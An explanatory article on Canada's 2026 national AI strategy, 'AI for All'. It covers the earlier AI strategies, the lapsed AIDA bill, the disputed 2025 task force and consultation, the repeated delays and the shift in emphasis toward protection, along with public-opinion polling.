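# Canada's 2026 national AI strategy: its delay, its change of emphasis and its contents

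## The announcement of 27 May 2026 and the policy it was to replace

AI for All is Canada's national strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), a federal plan whose measures range from privacy law and job training to data centres and foreign alliances. On 27 May 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters on his way into a meeting of Liberal members of Parliament, "It's coming out next week." He gave no details, Global News reported, and a spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, then declined to confirm a date. Solomon had promised the document by the end of 2025. Carney launched it on 4 June.

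The government had already published much of the outline in its spring economic statement, which listed the strategy's six pillars. According to The Canadian Press, in *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* (2026), these included new privacy and online safety laws, computing infrastructure under Canadian control, support for Canadian AI companies and AI training for the public. The government had promised two separate bills, on private-sector privacy and online harms, so it was still unclear how much regulation the strategy itself would contain.

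On 2 June Solomon told reporters to expect "lots on trust, lots on empowering workers, lots on building Canada" (CFJC Today, *Federal government's new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says*, 2026). Carney presented the plan two days later at Toronto General Hospital. He explained in his speech that he chose a hospital because the first large project under the strategy is a $200 million programme for AI in health care (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*). (All sums are in Canadian dollars.) The same day he visited start-ups at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre a few blocks away that dates from Canada's first AI strategy, nine years earlier.

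### The strategies of 2017 and 2021

Canada was the first country to launch a national AI strategy, as the Toronto think tank The Dais noted in its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*. The federal government announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy on 22 March 2017, according to Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2017), and put $125 million into its first phase, which ran to 2022. Canada had unusual expertise to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, whose ideas underlie much of modern AI, had all done major work at Canadian universities, and foreign employers were competing for people with their skills.

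The government did not run the programme itself. It gave the job to CIFAR, formerly the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit organization founded in 1982 that brings together researchers from different fields and countries. The new money came to about $25 million a year, more than the roughly $21 million that CIFAR had annually for its core work, by the figure in ISED's evaluation of its funding to CIFAR. (ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department in charge of the strategy.)

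Phase I mostly funded people. Through the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, CIFAR provided funding to recruit and retain leading researchers at Canadian universities. The strategy also supported three national institutes where many of the chairs work and train students: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Finance Minister Bill Morneau attended Vector's launch on 30 March 2017, a week after the strategy was announced, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). A smaller part of the programme covered national training and research on the effects of AI on society.

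By June 2022 CIFAR had recruited more than 100 chairs, half of them from abroad, and the institutes had trained over 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to the Government of Canada (2022). These figures do not show how many would have come or stayed without the funding, though the number recruited from abroad suggests that the chairs did attract researchers to Canada.

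The second phase was meant to bring this research into the economy. *Budget 2021* (2021) proposed $443.8 million over ten years, and François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the programme in June 2022. It added technical standards for AI and commercialization, which here means turning research into products and getting businesses to use them. The money for commercialization went to the three institutes and to the Global Innovation Clusters, five federally supported networks that fund joint projects between companies and researchers.

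| Purpose in phase II | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping academic researchers, and supporting research centres at the institutes | CIFAR | $162.2 million |
| Commercial AI projects, mainly with small and medium-sized companies | Global Innovation Clusters | $125 million |
| Turning research into applications and helping businesses adopt AI | Amii, Mila and Vector | $60 million |
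| Advanced research, training and the sharing of results | CIFAR | $48 million |
| Computing capacity for AI researchers | Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million |
| AI standards and ways to check that products meet them | Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million |

The first figure in the table comes from Research Money's coverage of the 2021 budget. The government's launch release gives $160 million instead, which leaves the parts about $2 million short of the total. With either figure, the policy shifted only partly toward commercialization. The clusters and the institutes' business work received $185 million, about 42 percent of the total, while more than half still went to academic research and the computers it needed. The government added $174 million in its 2024 Fall Economic Statement, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

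ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found mixed results. It called the funding foundational for Canadian AI, and 84 percent of the chairs surveyed rated the strategy as extremely important. The chairs are among its main beneficiaries, so their approval is weak evidence. The institutes trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year, counting online courses, but could not meet the demand from smaller companies. Only 4.7 percent of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, which put Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The evaluation also found poor coordination between the strategy and other federal programmes, with a risk of duplicated work.

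The programme's clearest failure was in delivering computing. The $40 million was to buy three systems for AI researchers, but choosing them took a year and three-quarters longer than planned because procurement involved many parties and equipment was scarce. Meanwhile, the spread of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, raised demand well beyond what the programme could supply. People involved in the programme described it to the evaluators as a stop-gap.

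AI for All succeeds this policy without cancelling it. CIFAR's phase II funding runs to 2031, and the government now plans to raise the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200, according to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The earlier strategies set no rules on how companies may build or use AI. The government had tried to set those rules in a separate law.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

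On 16 June 2022, six days before the launch of phase II, the government introduced Bill C-27. The bill combined three proposed acts: a new privacy law for the private sector, a law creating a related tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. According to Guilmain, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, AIDA would have set common requirements across Canada for the design, development and use of AI systems traded between provinces or countries, and banned some conduct that could seriously harm people. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained that whoever was responsible for a system would first have had to assess whether it was "high-impact". For high-impact systems, organizations would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have helped the industry minister enforce the act, and it would have become an offence to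 make available a system likely to cause serious harm, according to the law firm Blakes.

Critics objected that the bill left the term "high-impact" undefined, so companies could not tell from the text whether the main duties would apply to them. They also objected to how the government had written the bill. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, the government had placed AIDA inside a bill mainly about privacy, without significant consultation of industry or civil society beforehand. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) responded by sending a parliamentary committee amendments. These dealt with high-impact systems and the commissioner's role, divided duties among the companies that build and supply AI, and added obligations for general-purpose systems, which can serve many tasks.

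According to Gowling WLG, the committee was still going through the bill clause by clause when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ended the session, and the bill lapsed, as government bills do if they have not passed. The immediate cause had little to do with AI. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation the same day, amid what Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, called "a historic bout of political turbulence". But the bill had already been before Parliament for two and a half years, and the late rewriting of AIDA had made it slower to examine.

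The privacy half of the bill, which contained some AI rules, lapsed too. It would have let people ask an organization to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision that might significantly affect them, and the maximum penalty under the privacy act would have been $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was higher, according to the Library of Parliament. When Carney spoke in May 2026, Canada therefore had neither a general AI law nor the new private-sector privacy law proposed in Bill C-27.

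### The minister, the department and the provinces

Carney created the post of AI minister in May 2025, when he formed his cabinet after the April election. He gave it to Evan Solomon, a former television and radio journalist who had just won his first seat in Parliament. Solomon's full title is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, and he is also responsible for the federal agency that supports business in southern Ontario (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026).

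Solomon has less control over AI policy than his title suggests, because much of AI for All depends on colleagues he can press but not direct. He is in charge of the private-sector privacy bill, but The Canadian Press reported in May 2026 that Culture Minister Marc Miller was leading on online harms, including any rules for chatbots. A justice bill already before Parliament included a ban on sexual deepfakes, which are faked intimate images of real people. In its launch release, the Prime Minister's Office quoted two other ministers, Mélanie Joly, who is responsible for industry, and Patty Hajdu, who is responsible for jobs.

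He also has no department of his own. ISED, which he shares with Joly, published the strategy and has led the national AI programmes since 2017. It works mostly through contribution agreements, which are contracts to pay outside bodies such as CIFAR, the institutes and the clusters for agreed activities. This keeps civil servants out of scientific decisions such as which researchers to hire. It also spreads the work across many contracts, which helps to explain the weak coordination that the evaluators found.

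The constitution also limits what Ottawa can do. The provinces run hospitals, schools and universities, and they make most labour law; the federal rules cover only certain industries, such as banking, telecommunications and interprovincial transport. Several of the best-known promises in AI for All fall in these fields. Ottawa can pay for AI projects in hospitals, but it does not manage the hospitals. It can offer every college and university student an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user), but the provinces and the institutions decide what happens in the classroom. If an employer replaces staff with AI, provincial law usually governs the dismissals. The division of powers also helps explain why AIDA dealt with interprovincial trade and prohibited conduct, because that trade and criminal law are both federal matters.

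### What a national strategy is in law

A national strategy is a statement of what the government intends to do and has no legal force. The cabinet can adopt, change or drop it without a vote in Parliament. No company breaks the law by ignoring AI for All, and nobody can take the government to court merely for missing a target.

The plan needs other instruments to take effect. Spending requires money that Parliament has approved. Both earlier strategies first appeared as budget proposals, and Champagne launched phase II fourteen months after the 2021 budget. New duties for companies require a statute, which must pass the House of Commons and the Senate and receive royal assent. AIDA was still in committee when it lapsed. The government can, on its own authority, favour Canadian suppliers within the existing purchasing rules, sign cooperation agreements with other governments, and use funds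 that Parliament has already granted.

AI for All mixes all of these, often in the same grammatical form. "Canada will modernize consumer privacy legislation" is a promise to introduce a bill, which Parliament may amend or reject. "Canada will invest $500 million" in regional AI programmes is a promise to spend. Other commitments are only to investigate. By the 2026 budget, the Department of Finance is to "explore mechanisms" that would encourage people to reinvest gains from technology companies in new AI firms. A government spokesperson put the new and expanded funding at $2.3 billion, according to CFJC Today's *New $2.3B federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap'* (2026). That is about five times the 2021 budget commitment, though it covers a different period and a much wider range of activities.

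Few of the promises came with a schedule. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, described the document as high-level and light on timelines and details. Global News reported in *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) that Conservatives and independent experts made the same complaint about the 50-page document. Some vagueness is normal in a strategy, since the detail usually follows in budgets, bills and contracts. But without dates, it is hard to tell a late measure from one the government has quietly dropped. The government has also reserved the right to keep revising the plan as the technology changes.

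## The 2025 consultation and the dispute over who advised the government

Before the government wrote AI for All, Solomon appointed a temporary group of outside experts, the AI Strategy Task Force, and ISED opened a public consultation for the month of October 2025. Critics attacked both within days, mainly because so many of the experts worked in the technology industry.

### The Task Force

Solomon announced the task force on 24 September 2025 at All In, an AI conference in Montréal. He did not name its members then, but the government expected about 20, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Ottawa assembling AI task force as it prepares ‘refreshed’ strategy* (2025). Two days later in Toronto, he presented 26 members, listed in BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada’s AI Task Force*. He assigned each to one of eight themes: research and talent, adoption, commercialization, scaling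 companies, safety and trust, education and skills, infrastructure, or security. They had 30 days to consult their own networks and were to report in November.

The strategy gives the number of members as 28 because the government added two people after the first announcement. ISED's official list, *AI Strategy Taskforce*, includes two people who were not on the September list: Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto. By 7 October, a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM counted 27 members, including someone from a public-sector union. Meanwhile, a large group of Black academics had written to Solomon and Carney to protest that the Task Force had no Black members. According to Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the government then "hurriedly" added a Black law student,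 and Adeyemi is the only student on the official list.

The official list gives each member's post, so it is possible to count them by affiliation.

| Affiliation | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Blais (Moov.AI), Covent (independent adviser and technology executive), Gibson (VDURA), Gutiw (CGI), Keating (CoLab), Laplante (Royal Bank of Canada), Neufeld (samdesk), Pineau (Cohere), Rae (Aptum), Serbinis (League), Têtu (Coveo) | 11 |
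| Business groups | Bergen (Council of Canadian Innovators), Debow (Build Canada) | 2 |
| Investment and start-up support | Pichette (Inovia Capital), Sennik (Creative Destruction Lab) | 2 |
| Universities | Adeyemi, Agrawal, Gupta and Naylor (Toronto), Bowling (Alberta), Murphy (British Columbia), Owen (Center for Media, Technology and Democracy), Wells (Waterloo) | 8 |
| Civil society, including think tanks | Bruce (Centre for International Governance Innovation), Ouimette (Digital Moment), Ramadori (LawZero), Vinson (First Nations Technology Council) | 4 |
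| Labour | Ryan (CUPE) | 1 |

By this count, 15 of the 28 members came from companies, business groups or start-up finance. Some members could go in more than one row. Ajay Agrawal, for example, is a professor who also founded the Creative Destruction Lab, which helps start-ups grow. Business was most strongly represented in adoption, commercialization and scaling, the three themes closest to its interests. Of the ten members assigned to those themes, only Agrawal had no business post. Safety and trust had four members: a dean of engineering, the head of a research centre on media and democracy, Adeyemi, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models.

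The Task Force has since finished its work. On 2 October 2026 Carney launched a Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy should develop, according to ISED.

### The AI sprint and the government's summary

The public consultation, which the government called a 30-day national sprint, ran from 1 to 31 October 2025. People could answer 26 open questions in an online survey or email a submission. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says the government published the results on 2 February 2026. More than 11,300 people and organizations took part, making it the largest consultation in the department's history, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). They gave about 64,600 answers, or fewer than six each on average, so most participants skipped most of the questions. ISED also received close to 300 policy papers and letters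 that did not follow the survey.

The participants chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of Canadians. About 83 percent answered as individuals, and 19 percent described themselves as business representatives. Only 1,860 named the sector they worked in. Of these, 35 percent were in information technology and 15 percent in arts and entertainment. Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population, but it accounted for under 8 percent of those who gave a location. The answers are good evidence of the arguments people made, but not of how widely the public shares them.

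ISED used AI to process the answers. It ran them through SimpleSurvey, a tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, and through its own system, which used Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and ISED reported a success rate of at least 90 percent in sorting answers by what the respondent meant. Even at that rate, the models could have misfiled several thousand answers. ISED analysed the Task Force's reports in the same way. It copied or paraphrased some of the AI output in the published summary.

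On safety, respondents wanted risk-based certification standards, independent audits, and clear disclosure when an organization uses AI. Many distrusted generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and asked for strict rules with penalties. Respondents wanted AI to assist workers without replacing them, and asked for workplace training and lifelong learning. They also complained that companies use creative works without permission or payment, and wanted developers to obtain consent first and pay fairly.

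Many respondents worried about data centres' use of energy and water. They also wanted computing facilities under Canadian control, to reduce the country's reliance on foreign providers. These positions can conflict, since Canadian data centres also need energy and water. ISED recorded both without indicating how many people held each one or which should take priority.

Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a broader complaint of this kind in *An Illusion of Consensus*. He ran the Task Force's reports through ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the government's summary. He found that the experts had been blunter than the summary. They criticized slow procurement, for instance, and some thought grants shielded weak companies from the market. They also disagreed about regulation, while ISED presented trust as a goal everyone shared.

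Geist used the same kind of tool as the government, so his comparison has a similar weakness. But a reporter who read all 348 pages for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* reached much the same view, finding that members largely agreed on the problems but made varied and sometimes conflicting proposals. Dan Debow of Build Canada, an advocacy group founded by technology entrepreneurs, wanted light rules and no revival of AIDA. Mary Wells, the engineering dean, wanted red lines for the most dangerous uses and an independent body to monitor the government's own AI.

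The summary also made the public's views on regulation seem milder. Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found calls for "meaningful regulation", strict liability and penalties throughout the body of the document, but ISED's conclusion described a general consensus on certification standards, audits and AI literacy. Scassa argued that such tools amount to little more than self-regulation without a law behind them.

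Other objections concerned the method. Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, pointed out that ISED had not published its prompts or its criteria for classifying answers, and had not explained why it needed four models. Respondents could not refuse to have AI process their answers. ISED called the exercise "Canadian-centred", but three of the four models came from American companies, and ISED did not disclose whether any data had left the country. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that when the publication asked how the government had weighted the responses, Solomon's office pointed to the published summary and data without answering.

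ISED published every Task Force report and the raw survey data. Scassa noted that critics could check the summary only because of this, and that they had not needed to file access-to-information requests. She recommended that the government make publishing such material standard practice.

### The critics' case

The main protest was an open letter of October 2025, available from the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. About 40 organizations signed it, including both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, OpenMedia, PEN Canada, the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, YWCA Canada and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. Academics also signed, including Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and the sociologist of technology Lucy Suchman. The signatories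 asked for a new deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative Task Force and a rewritten survey, and refused to take part in the meantime.

They concluded that the government had already decided what it wanted and was using the consultation to make the decision look legitimate. They based this on the choice of advisers, the short deadline and the wording of the survey.

The signatories objected that the Task Force had no representatives of human rights or civil liberties groups, which the official list confirms, and that the communities most exposed to harm from AI had the least say. Scassa added that telling members to consult their own networks sounded like "insider networking", since people in business mostly know other people in business. Cultural organizations complained to a parliamentary committee that they had no seat either. The objection is weaker if it means that nobody on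 the Task Force would speak for the public. For example, Taylor Owen proposed a commission with the power to investigate online harms, and Adeyemi proposed a law on chatbot safety to protect young people.

As Scassa pointed out, the deadline was a problem mainly for groups with few staff. A women's shelter or a small business, unlike a large company, may have nobody to spare to write a submission. Scassa also noted that the public got no extension, while the Task Force's reports did not come out until February, though the publication date does not prove that the members were late.

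The complaint about the survey's wording is the easiest of the three to check, because ISED published all 26 questions. ISED did not ask whether Canada should adopt AI more widely, or where it should not. It asked where adoption had the "greatest potential", what was holding it back, and what would help Canadian companies to "own the podium". Three questions covered safety and trust, and others covered security risks and AI's limitations and biases. No question mentioned job losses, the environment or payment for creative work, but the open format left room for dissent, and respondents raised all three subjects themselves.

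The signatories also cited Solomon's remark that he wanted to move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. They took it as a sign that he did not understand how wide-ranging and well documented the harms of AI are.

In a second open letter, *Canada’s AI—Our Voices, Our Future*, civil society groups asked Solomon and several other ministers for a strategy based on inclusion, trust and shared values.

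### The People's Consultation on AI

The groups behind the October letter had promised their own consultation, and on 21 January 2026 they launched the People's Consultation on AI, run by an informal working group. Its supporters included the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, OpenMedia and Cynthia Khoo, a lawyer and senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026). CUPE, one of whose researchers had sat on the Task Force, also supported the rival consultation. Its national president, Mark Hancock, called for strong laws to protect workers.

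People could send a basic submission, write a more advanced one if they had relevant expertise, or hold a small meeting in their community, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). The organizers supplied guides and background material. They planned to close submissions on 15 March but accepted them until 23 March, so participants had about two months, twice as long as in the government's consultation.

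On 30 March Khoo emailed the submissions to Carney, Joly and Solomon. She said these views had been missing from the October sprint, partly because of the boycott and partly because the groups had lacked the capacity to respond. By then 275 people and organizations had signed the open letter. The organizers posted the submissions online, including twelve from local meetings.

The People's Consultation collected arguments and did not measure opinion. Marita (2026), a participant who forwarded Khoo's email to a discussion group, browsed some of the submissions and found that governance, regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright came up repeatedly. This is only one reader's impression, but nearly all of these subjects also feature prominently in the government's summary, even though many of the people most critical of its survey had stayed away. The two exercises differed more in what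 they invited people to discuss, as the People's Consultation asked whether Canada should adopt AI as well as how.

### The government's reply

Solomon defended the deadline, arguing that AI policy goes out of date quickly. He told an audience in Toronto that governments suffer from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and said, "We can't talk ourselves to death on this." He said the Task Force was balanced in many ways, including by region, though he did not expect everyone to like the list. His spokesperson later told The Canadian Press that the Task Force was diverse by region and industry.

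Some outsiders agreed with him about the pace. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency because Canada has been slow to adopt new technologies, though he too thought the Task Force leaned toward industry. Luc Vinet, who heads the AI research consortium IVADO, was positive overall.

The argument for urgency looks weaker in hindsight. The government missed its year-end target and published its summary on 2 February, the day the critics had proposed as the new deadline. The strategy came out four months later. An extension would have delayed the analysis, but the government could probably have given the public at least a few more weeks without holding up the strategy.

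The government had a stronger answer to the criticism about representation. It added two members to the Task Force after the first complaints and heard from people outside it. The Cultural Policy Hub, for example, made a submission to the consultation sprint and noted that the cultural sector had also given its views at a national summit on AI and culture in Banff. In his foreword to the strategy, Solomon wrote that the government had listened to Indigenous leaders and to arts, labour and environmental groups, and that the document reflected their concerns.

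### What the government adopted

One way to test the charge of industry influence is to compare the Task Force's proposals with the text ISED published in June 2026. The Logic reported that members asked for more money for start-ups, larger tax breaks and more government purchases from Canadian suppliers, and that several wanted Ottawa to concentrate on a few promising companies.

Much of this is in the strategy. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, recommended that the government name and support national champions such as Cohere. Inovia has invested in Cohere, whose chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, was also on the Task Force. In the strategy, the government promised to keep Canada's foundation models (large AI models that can be adapted to many tasks) at home and to help sell them abroad. It gave a full page to Cohere and LawZero, a non-profit that develops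 safe AI and whose co-president, Sam Ramadori, was another Task Force member. This is the critics' best evidence, since people with a stake in particular organizations gave advice that stood to benefit those organizations. It is not evidence of misconduct, and the members' affiliations and reports were public.

Industry did not get everything it asked for, though. Michael Serbinis, who runs the health technology company League, wanted several funds, including a $2 billion growth fund for young AI companies, but the government announced a growth fund of $500 million. Debow wanted founders and investors to be able to defer capital gains tax when they reinvest in private Canadian companies, but the government promised only to explore ways of encouraging reinvestment.

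The proposals and the strategy match most clearly on health care. Cari Covent proposed "AI Mission Canada", a programme that would include tools to help hospitals cut waiting times. Agrawal suggested five large national projects, one of which could aim to shorten health-care waits. The strategy's $200 million health programme is the first of several planned "AI missions", and the government lists shorter emergency-room waits among its possible benefits. Covent came from business and Agrawal from a university, and respondents to the public survey had also named health care as a priority, so it would be hard to describe the programme as a measure for industry alone.

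The government adopted some of each side's positions on regulation. It wanted online safety laws and safer chatbots, as Owen and Adeyemi did, and planned a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, as respondents had requested. But the strategy includes no list of forbidden uses and no independent AI regulator. It also does not revive AIDA, so it is closer to Debow's position on a general AI law than to Wells's.

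The public's requests on copyright had the least effect. Respondents wanted developers to ask creators for consent and to pay them. The strategy offers $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms", but makes no commitment on consent or payment when companies train AI on creators' work. On the environment, the government wrote that it would link new data centres to clean energy and robust standards, but it did not include this in the "key actions" it lists for most other subjects.

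The comparison shows that business proposals for funding and national champions fared better than public demands for copyright protection, but it cannot show that the advisers caused this. At All In, before the Task Force began its work, Solomon had already named his priorities: capital, customers and computing power for Canadian companies, along with consumer trust, new privacy law and a cloud service under Canadian control. All of them reappear in AI for All. This fits the complaint that the government had already largely made up its mind better than the complaint that industry advisers changed its mind, although Solomon also chose the advisers.

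## The missed deadlines and the change of emphasis, from late 2025 to May 2026

When Solomon announced the Task Force in September 2025, he said the new strategy was originally due at the end of 2026, but that Canada "can't afford to wait" (BetaKit, *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule*, 2025). Over the next eight months, he missed his own deadline of the end of 2025 and then a second one. When describing the plan, he also began to talk less about the economic gains from AI and more about safety and jobs.

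### The promised dates and the explanations

| Date | When the strategy would appear | Reason given for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | By the end of 2025 | |
| 3 December 2025 | "In the new year" | None |
| 23 January 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | None reported |
| 31 March 2026 | "Very soon" | Other issues and parliamentary business |
| April 2026 | "Very soon" | The need to "get it right" and to hear from every group |
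| 4 May 2026 | "Very soon" | AI's impact had changed and consultations were continuing |
| 7 May 2026 | No date | None reported |
| 27 May 2026 (Carney) | "Next week" | None reported |

Solomon announced the first delay to the House of Commons science and research committee without explaining it, according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). He insisted that the strategy was still ahead of schedule. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, replied, "We don't need a new mission statement, minister, we need a strategy." Whether the strategy was ahead depended on which schedule Solomon meant. In September he had said it would be finished "almost two years ahead of schedule", as Global News reported in *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, minister says* (2025), and in April 2026 he told the Senate it would be almost a year and a half ahead.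 The June launch was about seven months early measured against the end of 2026, but five months later than he had promised.

In January the cabinet discussed the plan at a retreat in Quebec City, with Joelle Pineau of Cohere as a guest. Osman (2026), in *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa’s focus in Q1, Solomon says*, reported that the minister would not say whether the plan would come with funding. Ten days later ISED published the results of the public consultation, so sorting the 64,600 answers cannot explain the months of delay that followed.

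The first reported explanation for the delay came on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, when Solomon blamed other issues and parliamentary business but added that the government was still open to new measures (Hemmadi (2026), in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events*). On 4 May he gave a different reason. "The impact of AI has changed and we are consulting," he said, citing recent meetings with labour leaders, environmentalists and young people (Karadeglija (2026), in *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*). The two explanations are compatible if the government reopened a nearly finished draft, but Solomon did not say that it had. He was also now using the speed of change in AI to justify taking longer, after citing it in September as a reason to hurry.

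On 27 May, The Canadian Press noted that public debate had moved toward safety and social effects since Solomon's original promise, and that Canada had grown closer to countries that favour regulation. It presented both developments as background and did not say that either had delayed the strategy.

### From economic benefits to protection

Solomon gave his first speech as minister on 10 June 2025, at an Ottawa event held by the think tank Canada 2020. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). He argued that the United States and China had no interest in constraints and that it would be a waste of time for Canada to adopt them alone. His four priorities were to expand the Canadian AI industry, increase adoption, build trust and secure Canadian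 control over the technology. He planned to focus regulation on privacy and data protection.

This matched Prime Minister Carney's mandate letter, which had told ministers to raise productivity by "deploying AI at scale", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. In Paris the same week, Solomon said he feared that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us", though he also worried about AI development without ethics or values. He therefore raised safety from the start, but mostly discussed regulation as something that could slow the economy.

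He was still denying any change in December, when Canada signed AI agreements with Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. "Our position is exactly where we have been," he told The Canadian Press (*Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy*, 2025). He described a "sweet spot" between over-regulation in Europe and the approach of the United States and China. He planned to bring back the privacy provisions of Bill C-27, but not its wide-ranging rules on AI.

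By 14 April 2026, when he answered questions in the Senate, Solomon was putting protection first. He said the strategy would have three chapters, "protect", "empower" and "build", according to the transcript in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a senator asked whether the government would keep letting organizations define their own standards, he answered that it would "not rely simply on self-regulation". He still wanted Canadians to use more AI, but he now argued that they would do so only if they trusted it.

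Two weeks later, on 28 April, the government published the first official outline. The Government of Canada's *Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026) had a short passage on "Artificial Intelligence for All", with six pillars in this order:

1. **Protection:** modern privacy and online safety laws, national expertise in AI safety, and secure government systems.
2. **Skills:** AI training and education for everyone, good jobs, and a place for Canadian voices, languages and culture.
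3. **Adoption:** faster uptake among small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), better public services, and "pro-worker, industrial AI technologies".
4. **Infrastructure:** sovereign compute, meaning processing power under Canadian control, and more AI researchers.
5. **Canadian companies:** capital for growth, and the government as an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders help a young company to expand.
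6. **Alliances:** common standards, joint investment and access to foreign markets.

The government attached no money or dates to the pillars, so their order did not show what it would spend most on. Sonja Solomun, deputy director of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, saw a "discernible shift" toward safety (Global News' *What's in the AI strategy?* (2026)). Grace Lee Reynolds, who runs the Toronto innovation hub MaRS, read the same text as a sign that the government viewed AI as an economic opportunity and "not just a technology to regulate" (BetaKit's *AI strategy pillars, new SMB procurement program revealed* (2026)). The list supported both readings, since protection came first but adoption, infrastructure and companies made up half of it.

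Solomun also found gaps and wanted rules for chatbots, an explanation of how the government would hold AI companies accountable, and a framework for the environmental costs of data centres. A spokesperson for Solomon told Global News that "modern privacy" laws would include protections for copyright and intellectual property, a broader meaning than the term suggests.

Wendy Wong, a professor at the University of British Columbia who studies AI and human rights, told Global News that the February consultation summary put economic benefits first and made security and citizen engagement feel like "secondary thoughts". The April outline put protection first and skills second. The comparison is imperfect because a summary of consultation responses is not a plan, but together with Solomon's denial in December, it suggests that most of the change in order came in early 2026.

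Jobs were the last theme to become more prominent. Carney had said in January that making the most of AI would require "fundamental reforms" to education, skills training and social welfare. On 4 May Solomon said the strategy would address "the changing needs of labour", and three days later he announced that he would soon set up an advisory group with labour leaders. *Ottawa to enlist advisors on AI's impact on workers* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that workers in telecommunications and the public service were by then asking for limits on how their employers could use AI. Solomon said the government was interested in practical uses and not in "the pom poms or the pitchforks", meaning AI's promoters and its opponents.

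### Public opinion

Canadians were already wary of AI when Solomon took office. In a 30-country Ipsos survey released in June 2025, they were the least enthusiastic about products and services that use AI, Global News reported. Thirty-one percent said such products excited them, while two-thirds said AI products made them nervous.

The polling firm Leger surveyed 1,518 people online from 22 to 25 August 2025, and 85 percent agreed that governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use. According to CFJC Today's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025), 57 percent agreed strongly. Almost half worried that AI would contribute to cognitive decline. Leger could not give a margin of error because the poll was online.

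The Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit polling organization, published a survey on 2 June 2026, two days before the launch. HCAMag's *Can governments ‘heavily regulate’ AI and tech companies?* reported that 68 percent of respondents thought governments should heavily regulate AI and technology companies "even if doing so slows development", while 16 percent would leave regulation to the private sector. But three-quarters doubted that any government could keep up with the technology, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026). Two-thirds would oppose a data centre where they live.

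Leger's 85 percent and Angus Reid's 68 percent cannot show whether support for regulation rose or fell, because the pollsters asked different questions. Leger asked about safe and ethical use, which few people would oppose, while Angus Reid asked about heavy regulation and mentioned a drawback. The Leger poll does show that a large majority wanted regulation in August 2025, when Solomon was promising to put less emphasis on it. Public opinion can therefore help explain why he changed his message, but not why he did so in the spring of 2026. The Angus Reid poll came too late to have influenced him.

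A 2026 web survey of 1,700 adults found that AI use was growing, especially among younger people, but that many people were still concerned about its effects, according to the Diversity Institute's *AI and Chat Use* (2026).

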